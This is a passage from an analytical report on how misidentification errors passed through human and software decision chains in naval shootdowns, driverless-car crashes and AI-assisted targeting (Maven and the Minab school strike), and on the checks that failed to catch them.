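The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recorded data were accurate and instead blamed the false altitude reports largely on stress. Crowe wrote that Aegis "performed as designed" and called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake of the day. Three other crew members supported the one who reported the aircraft descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

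In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Dotterway (1992) compared the recorded data with the altitudes, speeds and distances that witnesses remembered. Her statistical analysis supported Rogers's argument that the crew had confused two aircraft because of the track numbers. She concluded that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought, and that the crew had lacked feedback that would have exposed the confusion. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the same school, more cautiously treats the mixed-up numbers as one possible explanation.

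Dotterway worked from unclassified records and interviewed Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the answer. Witnesses' memories of a few frantic minutes are also a poor basis for statistics. The reported speed may be better evidence, because stress could make someone misread a rising altitude as a falling one but would less easily explain why the speed was wrong too.

Both explanations are compatible with Crowe's verdict that Aegis performed as designed, since the design could itself allow a track number to be reused too soon. But they suggest different remedies. Training might help a crew cope with stress, while software could keep an old number out of use for a while or warn anyone who requested it that the track had a new one. Crowe recommended work on the displays, including a direct indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

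The false altitude probably wasn't the main reason Rogers fired. He had announced that he would shoot if the aircraft didn't change course when it was 20 miles away, and the altitude reports he received were correct until it was about 15 miles away. The first false report came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. It may have removed a last reason to hold back, but by then he already believed that an F-14 was flying towards him during a battle.

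### The frigate captain who kept his doubts to himself

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and the data link gave its captain, David Carlson, nearly the same picture that Rogers had. Carlson saw an aircraft that was climbing, flying fairly slowly and emitting no radar signals. He had his crew point the ship's missile-guidance radar at it, which a fighter's warning equipment would detect. Iranian military aircraft usually turned back when US ships did this, but this one flew on.

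Cox writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner. In Carlson's own account to the U.S. Naval Institute, he decided only that it was not a threat, and his crew recognised the civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. In both accounts, he didn't tell Rogers what he thought. He knew that Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team, and reasoned, "He must know something I don't know."

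Carlson had little time to change his mind. Rogers announced his intention when the Airbus was 20 miles away and authorised the launch when it was 11 miles away. At about six miles a minute, the Airbus covered the distance between those points in 90 seconds. Carlson later accepted some responsibility for not pressing for a second look.

The Vincennes was better equipped but did not have better evidence to justify deferring to it. Its main extra evidence was a reply from the wrong aircraft. Carlson's doubts were useful because he had formed them from the tracked aircraft's behaviour, despite hearing the F-14 label. Because he stayed silent, Rogers had no sign that anyone outside the Vincennes disagreed.

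Carlson thought Rogers was reckless, and he gave his account after the outcome was known. But the Vincennes's own recordings support his reading of the aircraft. They show it climbing continuously and sending a civilian code.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after takeoff from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation.

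The 2021 final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board traced the first error to the mobile launcher's heading. The crew had moved the launcher without realigning it properly, so every direction it measured was wrong by about 105 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but it seemed to the operator to be approaching Tehran from the southwest.

This was an extreme registration error. An aircraft 10 kilometres away would have appeared about 16 kilometres from its true position, with its altitude and speed still correct. The operator relied on the false direction when he classified the airliner as a threat. Comparing the system's position for any departing airliner with air traffic control's would have exposed the misalignment.

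The operator tried to report the target to his command, but the board found that the message never arrived. Although the rules forbade him to fire without approval, nothing in the equipment prevented it, and he fired without receiving an answer.

Iran was investigating its own forces, and the public account of the misalignment and the lost message depends on what those forces disclosed. In 2021, a Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but criticised Iran for offering too little evidence to support its explanation.

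### USS Gettysburg and the missing identities

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile missed the other jet by one or two aircraft lengths. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken both jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni group that had attacked the carrier's strike group with missiles and drones that night.

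The Navy released a redacted investigation a year later. In its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake. The summary doesn't mention the cruiser's faulty equipment, which the investigation describes at length.

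The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the crew's descriptions of several intermittent IFF faults. Sometimes the display showed stale replies or didn't show replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF. Sometimes IFF did not correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, the network that builds shared tracks from several ships' radar measurements, so the ship could have an accurate track of a friendly jet and a friendly reply from it without connecting the two.

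*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, reports that the ship's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours, there were five failures and resets that nobody reported up the chain of command, although the strike group's standing orders required working IFF on every ship.

IFF failed about 77 times in a week without a shootdown, which suggests that faulty IFF alone was not enough to cause one. However, the ship spent part of that week outside the Red Sea, so many of the failures occurred when nobody was likely to shoot.

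Other sources of identity were also unreliable. Aircraft on Link 16 regularly report their own position and identity, but the Gettysburg's Link 16 connection had failed repeatedly in the preceding days. It was down for about three hours that evening, though it came back more than two hours before the shootdown. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead had radar problems. The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

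The people on duty didn't know that IFF was down. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over in the ship's combat information centre, where the crew monitors the air picture, while the jets were returning. The jets were unknown contacts to the new operators.

An IFF fault can change what a missing reply means. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five unidentified contacts approaching the ship is a missile, and that working IFF gets a reply from 95 percent of friendly aircraft. A contact that doesn't reply is then 83 percent likely to be a missile. If IFF is down, friendly aircraft don't show a reply either, and the probability stays at 20 percent. The display is blank in both cases, so a crew that doesn't know about the fault can't tell them apart.

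According to Marine Corps Times, people on the Gettysburg also wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Some were still in the air, including jets that had been refuelling others. Shukla notes that the carrier controlled the fighters while the Gettysburg was in charge of missile defence, so the people who knew where the jets were and the people deciding whether to shoot were on different ships. The Gettysburg's crew had only a few printed slides from the planning briefing, and these did not include the plan for the defending fighters.

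The simplest unused check was to ask the carrier which aircraft were still out. The first jet had already contacted the carrier's approach controllers and was descending to land when the Gettysburg fired. Reporting the IFF failures at the shift change would also have helped, because the new operators would have known that a missing reply meant little.

### Five minutes without a cease-fire order

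The Gettysburg detected the two contacts about a minute before its crew announced over the radio that they were engaging the first. The announcement gave others a chance to object. The strike group worked under "command by negation", in which a subordinate may act unless a superior countermands the action, just as an autonomous weapon may act unless a human vetoes it.

At 11:25 p.m. UTC, the strike group's legal officer saw friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the strike group, went almost five minutes without ordering anyone to break off, hold fire or cease fire. According to The War Zone, the investigation also found that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

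The second launch came about 40 seconds after the first, so only a very quick order could have prevented the attack on the second jet. The investigation still found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second launch, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. It also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the whole incident.

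Shukla argues that command by negation suits a battle when every system works and everyone can see the battle clearly, and that the known faults called for tighter control. But requiring approval for every shot takes time. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 80 seconds, and a ship whose radio link fails might get no answer. One alternative would be to require approval only when IFF or the data link is down and the contact is not about to hit the ship, though this would work only if the crew knew about the fault.

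### The repairs and the finding against the captain

A Navy officer told reporters that the problem of connecting IFF with other systems affected ships "across the board", not only the Gettysburg or other cruisers. By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in the Aegis weapon system and had started 15 training initiatives. The software work was still under way. The spending shows that the Navy took the faults seriously, but it does not measure how often IFF still fails to attach a reply to the right track.

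The investigators still held the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, responsible. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), and faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. They accepted that Hodges had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it, but concluded that he could have understood and reduced the problems with both the equipment and the crew's skills.

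The strike group's limited time together makes it harder to assign blame to one person. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour, and the Navy hasn't disclosed whether it punished him.

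In 1988, Navy investigators concluded that Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, had acted prudently on the information he used. The Gettysburg investigators applied a stricter standard, judging the decision against all the information available to Hodges. By that standard, the accurate altitude and the civilian code on the Vincennes's own system would have counted against Rogers. A captain can act prudently on the information he uses even when the people and systems supplying it are failing badly, so clearing him is weak evidence that they worked.

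### People between the stages

None of these three chains selected a target and fired on its own, so the shootdowns are poor evidence of how a fully automatic chain would behave. Such a chain might have done better on the Vincennes in one respect, because software that kept following the Airbus under its new track number would have had the correct altitude. But software that treated any unidentified aircraft approaching from a military airfield as hostile could still have fired, and no officer would have been there to suggest that the aircraft was an airliner.

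The cases also suggest that adding people between stages does not always add checks. A person who passes on a number or reads out an altitude is another stage with its own error rate. Carlson could act as a check because he examined the aircraft's behaviour himself, but he had no clear duty to report a disagreement. The Iranian operator was required to wait for approval but was able to fire without it. On the Gettysburg, an objection from the carrier could have stopped the launch, but the rules treated silence as consent.

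As with the Patriot shootdowns, judging how often such checks work would require counting the mistakes that crews caught in time. The day before the Vincennes fired, another US cruiser warned off two Iranian aircraft by radio. In the Red Sea, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times, and more than 30 US surface warships took part in the fighting. Their crews must have seen friendly aircraft on their screens many times.

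On the night of the shootdown, the Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it, so at least one mistake may have been caught.

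## Driverless-car crashes in which perception errors reached the planner

In a driverless car, perception software sends data on the objects it detects and their predicted paths straight to the planner, which chooses when to steer and brake. On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, people stood between the sensors and the decision to fire. Investigators have published detailed accounts of two crashes in which the planner acted on wrong information. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged another along the road in 2023. Both cars recorded their software's output several times a second, so investigators could follow the errors more closely than in most of the shootdowns.

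### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian:

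| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
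| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

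Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so after most of the changes in classification the software predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software assigned her the wrong goal, because a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would normally continue along it and pass beside the Uber car. At a typical walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have covered nearly 8 metres, or about two lanes, in those 5.6 seconds, but the software never predicted that she would cross.

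In Pan and colleagues' terms, the wrong classifications were primary errors and the wrong predicted paths were largely propagated errors. The car tracked the pedestrian's position until the crash, but the prediction stage discarded good data because of a bad label. A correct and steady label would probably have helped, because the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, even though it assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks.

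### A one-second wait to rule out false alarms

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner prepared to steer to the right around the woman, whom the perception system had classified as a stationary object. That plan would have worked if she had been standing still. Within 0.3 seconds she was fully in the car's path, the plan was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

The software then held back hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the operator in the driver's seat time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could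 no longer prevent the collision. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The delay used up most of the remaining time, but by then the software could not have prevented the crash within Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 miles per hour, and that the quicker build-up Uber later allowed would have reduced it to between 20 and 25. The software had already lost more time by taking 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency after detecting the pedestrian.

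A different braking rule might have saved the woman. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and their brake commands could conflict. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, partly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but when a British research group repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

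The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. She could override the software, but it did not warn her that she needed to. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier.

### The Cruise crash

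On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an unoccupied Cruise robotaxi. Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned on the crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering firm Exponent.

The robotaxi had correctly classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, a Nissan. It predicted that their paths would meet, but its software checked only for collisions involving the robotaxi. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi classified and tracked her only intermittently. It braked a quarter of a second before impact because it detected something in the space ahead, and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

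Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had started to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane, but that would have required an instant response. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) concludes that the robotaxi had enough time to avoid her. Exponent doubts that it could have done so even by reacting to the Nissan's collision with her, but this seems inconsistent with Exponent's own figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so the robotaxi had about 2.1 seconds to start braking.

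The events after the impact are a clearer case of a propagated error. The collision software worked out where an object had hit the car from the object's track just before the impact. By then the woman was too close and too low for the laser scanners to detect more than her raised leg, so her tracked position was wrong. The software therefore registered an impact with the side of the car, although the front had hit her and a wheel had run over her.

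For a side impact of this kind, the robotaxi's rule was to pull over to the outermost lane, which is sensible after a minor knock because it takes the car out of traffic. For a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the rule was to make an emergency stop. The robotaxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

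A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed where it was if either the track or the map had been right.

Exponent ruled out the unstable classification as a cause of the pull-over, because the collision software treated every non-vehicle object as a pedestrian. So a more accurate classifier would not have prevented the dragging unless it also improved the track. In the Uber crash, by contrast, the label determined how the software used the position data.

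A side camera on the robotaxi showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made its wheels turn at different speeds. The software treated this difference as a fault in the car and stopped it, without recognising that anyone was underneath. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

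Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move, since it had just lost track of a pedestrian it had probably hit. The assistants were available, but a twentieth of a second was too short for them to check the car's decision.

These findings depend heavily on Cruise, whose data and documents Exponent used in its analysis. The published version has many technical details blacked out, but it still includes conclusions unfavourable to Cruise, such as the finding that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate.

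### Parallels with combat identification

Air-defence software normally keeps a track when its label changes from "unknown" to "hostile". Uber's software treated a new label almost as a new object, which had much the same effect as losing a radar track and starting again. The opposite error occurs when software swaps two aircraft, so that each label stays the same but is attached to the wrong aircraft. Designers therefore need separate estimates of the software's certainty about an object's type and about its motion, so that doubt about one doesn't erase or falsely confirm the other.

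The Cruise pull-over resembles the Patriot battery's response to the Tornado. In both cases the software chose a category that determined the procedure, and the procedure suited that category but did not allow for the chance that it was wrong. Staying put after a minor side impact blocks a lane for a while, whereas pulling over with a person under the car can kill them, so even a small probability that someone is there would favour staying put.

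Uber's car needed to brake, and it might have saved a life by slowing down sooner instead of waiting for confirmation, but Cruise's car had already stopped, and waiting would have prevented the dragging. A missile battery is usually in a position like the Cruise car's when its target is a friendly aircraft, and like the Uber car's when the target is a real missile. No fixed delay suits both situations, so the rule for when to act has to depend on which mistake would be worse and how much time remains.

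### Repairs and recalls

Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object was reclassified, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It removed the one-second delay before braking, let the car brake hard even if that would only make a crash less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

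In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This shows that the repairs worked on a case the engineers already knew, but not which repairs were necessary. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay. But it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 before the crash, so the tests may have been too limited to reveal an increase.

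Cruise recalled its software in November 2023. According to records from NHTSA, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, the company said the defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still. California had already suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, accusing the company of failing to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

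More recent recalls involve similar behaviour. Waymo, a large robotaxi service, recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). That evidently didn't solve the whole problem, because in November Waymo issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, which could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

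California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the state acted because three cars had entered construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. Passing a slow vehicle is normally reasonable, so the last case looks like another action that would have suited a different situation. But the behaviour alone doesn't show which stage failed. Perception might have missed the police car's lights, or reported them correctly to a planner that had no suitable rule. Similarly, a car could enter a closed lane because it missed a sign, relied on an old map or planned badly with accurate information. These recalls are therefore weak evidence of the mechanism seen in the Uber and Cruise crashes.

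### How often such crashes happen

Like the shootdowns, the Uber and Cruise crashes can't show how often perception errors cause harm. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they had encountered jaywalking pedestrians while testing. The software's weakness must have been present in many of those encounters, but nobody has published how often it produced a wrong path without causing harm.

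Quinn Emanuel describes the San Francisco crash as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. Under the same assumptions as for the Patriot shootdowns, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of such injuries runs from about one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000. The estimate of roughly one per five million miles is likely to be too high, because the miles were counted only up to the crash that prompted the count.

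Waymo's cars have driven much further, and the company publishes comparisons in which they have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These comparisons are much better evidence about overall safety than two investigated crashes, but they come from Waymo itself, and their accuracy depends on how well the human figures reflect the roads and conditions its cars drive in.

An injury rate, however, is a poor measure of how well a chain contains its errors. It includes crashes that other drivers caused, such as the 33 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which another vehicle hit an Uber test car. It also leaves out errors that reached the planner without hurting anyone, such as Waymo's closed-lane fault, from which the company reported no collisions or injuries.

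## Records of AI-supported target selection

Waymo publishes how far its cars drive and how often they crash, but no military publishes comparable figures for software that helps choose targets. Those figures would have to include how many sites or people the software examined, how many it recommended attacking, and how many of those were civilian. Outsiders instead know about a few strikes that went wrong, mostly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

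Much of the public evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the US military. It belongs to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose algorithms detect people and vehicles in images and drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the system combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text on a single display. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it can also suggest targets and help staff choose how to hit them, reducing hours or days of work to minutes. The system therefore covers most of the chain from detection to recommendation, and people approve the strikes.

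On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Missiles also hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran, that day.

### What is on the record about Minab

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, including 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

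The US government has conceded much less. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which is running the war, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

The military knows more than it has published. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that the first two stages of a routine damage assessment pointed to the United States within a week. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally review all the satellite images and other intelligence on a strike. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced it, and that Central Command had received the investigators'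 findings in April.

Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the 3 November midterm elections. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them. There is therefore no official account of how the school became a target, and the other details come from unnamed officials and satellite images.

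Sources differ on how many people died. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, lists at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. O'Connor gives 156 killed, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 killed, including 168 children and 14 adults. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. All of these counts describe the same strike, so the differences don't affect how often the chain chose a wrong target.

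### How the school stayed on the target list

The school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. It was once part of the same compound. Three accounts describe its later history. Yuan's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), relays CNN's description of satellite images. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carries a similar analysis by the Washington Post. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the military's databases.

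| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Images show the school and the base in one compound |
| 2015–2016 | The school gets a fence and its own entrance |
| 2017 | Google Earth shows an outdoor play area |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst notices the changes and records them |
| December 2025 | An image shows many people playing in the schoolyard |
| February 2026 | US records still list the site as military, and missiles hit the school |

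The analyst's note could have stopped the error seven years before the strike. But the analyst wrote it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so it never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Outdated target data was a problem before Maven. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the data was 10 or 20 years old. Iran's navy was also a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains both databases and concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026).

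Old images can't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence had stood for about three years, and the analyst had already noticed the changes. If the date is right, someone could have found the error by rechecking the images already in use. Reviewers may have repeatedly checked other things and kept the old label.

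KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported that Central Command created the strike coordinates from the agency's outdated information. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported that in March, investigators did not yet know how that information had reached Central Command or whether the agency had newer information.

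The label was an example of a stale identity, as described earlier. It had probably been correct when somebody entered it, and every later stage treated it as current.

### Warnings about old data

In July, CNN reported that commanders had received warnings before the war. According to Common Dreams, three sources said senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the software staff use to develop targets.

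Yuan, citing the same CNN report, adds that both databases indicated that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. Under pressure from the Pentagon to supply targets quickly, analysts first updated the information on mobile targets that could threaten US forces, such as aircraft and missile launchers. When the war began, they had not updated it for many lower-priority targets, including the site in Minab.

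On this account, the warnings covered a large part of the list and did not single out the school. A warning attached to hundreds of sites doesn't show which of them have changed, and most may still have been military. Commanders who had seen many such warnings could easily have come to treat them as routine, much as operators stop responding to an alarm that is usually false. But acting on these warnings would have required only the time to look at the sites again.

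Updating mobile targets first made sense, because their positions change within hours and they were the most dangerous. But the other targets didn't have to go ahead without an update, because a naval compound that had stood in the same place for more than a decade would still have been there a few days later.

Commanders also had an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but the report does not make clear whether it vetted them using this procedure. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

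### Two accounts of Maven's part

Albergotti's article appeared in the news outlet Semafor less than three weeks after the strike. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They described the Guards' compound as a "deliberate" target, one that staff select long in advance. It had probably been on a list that the military built up over decades and that military lawyers review. The sources said AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would also have looked at the target a day or two before the strike, but they had little reason to doubt it because their information was outdated.

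Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than people can. An internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

In September, Bloomberg published a different account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still listed the school as a Guards facility, and Maven then recommended attacking the site on the first day, though Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that had changed the specialists' role.

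*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, adds that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one and that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The title overstates the case, because the Pentagon has published no findings and Bloomberg's sources named AI as one cause among several.

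Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

In both accounts, the first error was a human failure to change the label. On Bloomberg's account, Maven's recommendation propagated this error, which is compatible with Palantir's reply. But if some staff relied on Maven to catch old intelligence, and Palantir did not consider that part of Maven's function, then neither the software nor those staff were checking the label.

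The accounts conflict on how the site reached the strike list. Semafor reported that it came from a list people had compiled and that AI played little part. Bloomberg reported that Maven had also recommended it. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on this point because they took part in the review, whereas Semafor's were describing how the process normally works. But all the sources were anonymous, and officials may have reasons to blame software for their colleagues' mistakes, just as Palantir has a commercial reason to blame the data.

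Experiments on automation bias make over-reliance plausible, but they can't show whether it changed the outcome in Minab. That depends on what staff would have done without Maven. They had reviewed the building several times at a slower pace without changing its label, so a few more hours with the same records might not have helped. A civilian-harm specialist who looked up the site in public sources would have had a better chance of catching the error.

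Reports also differ on what Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that the military used with Maven, did. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Even if Claude only summarised documents, an accurate summary of outdated ones would repeat the old label.

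A later test bears on Albergotti's claim that AI would have been unlikely to make the error. In November, Vals, which evaluates AI models, ran simulated trials in which the newer Claude Opus 5.5 mistook a primary school in Iran for a military target 69 to 72 percent of the time, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). This is a reason not to assume that a capable model will notice a school. But repeated trials on one school don't give a false alarm rate for schools in general, and the test doesn't show what Maven's software did in February.

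### Changes at Central Command

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff now use more public information about civilian activity near a target. Central Command has also tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before it authorises a strike.

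The public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it comes from outside the military databases. If Maven checked a label only against the records that produced it, the two would match even if the label were wrong. In Minab, a map or a business listing could have contradicted the label.

Maven still can't correct the official databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the school from that week's list, the site could return as a military target in the next plan unless somebody also changes the database. The flag would then have met the same fate as the analyst's 2019 note.

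Nobody has published how many wrong targets the new checks have caught or how many sound ones they flag. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could lead to deadly errors. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide on strikes. Commanders also made the decisions on 28 February, so their role is little evidence that the checks work.

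### The vehicle at Barisha

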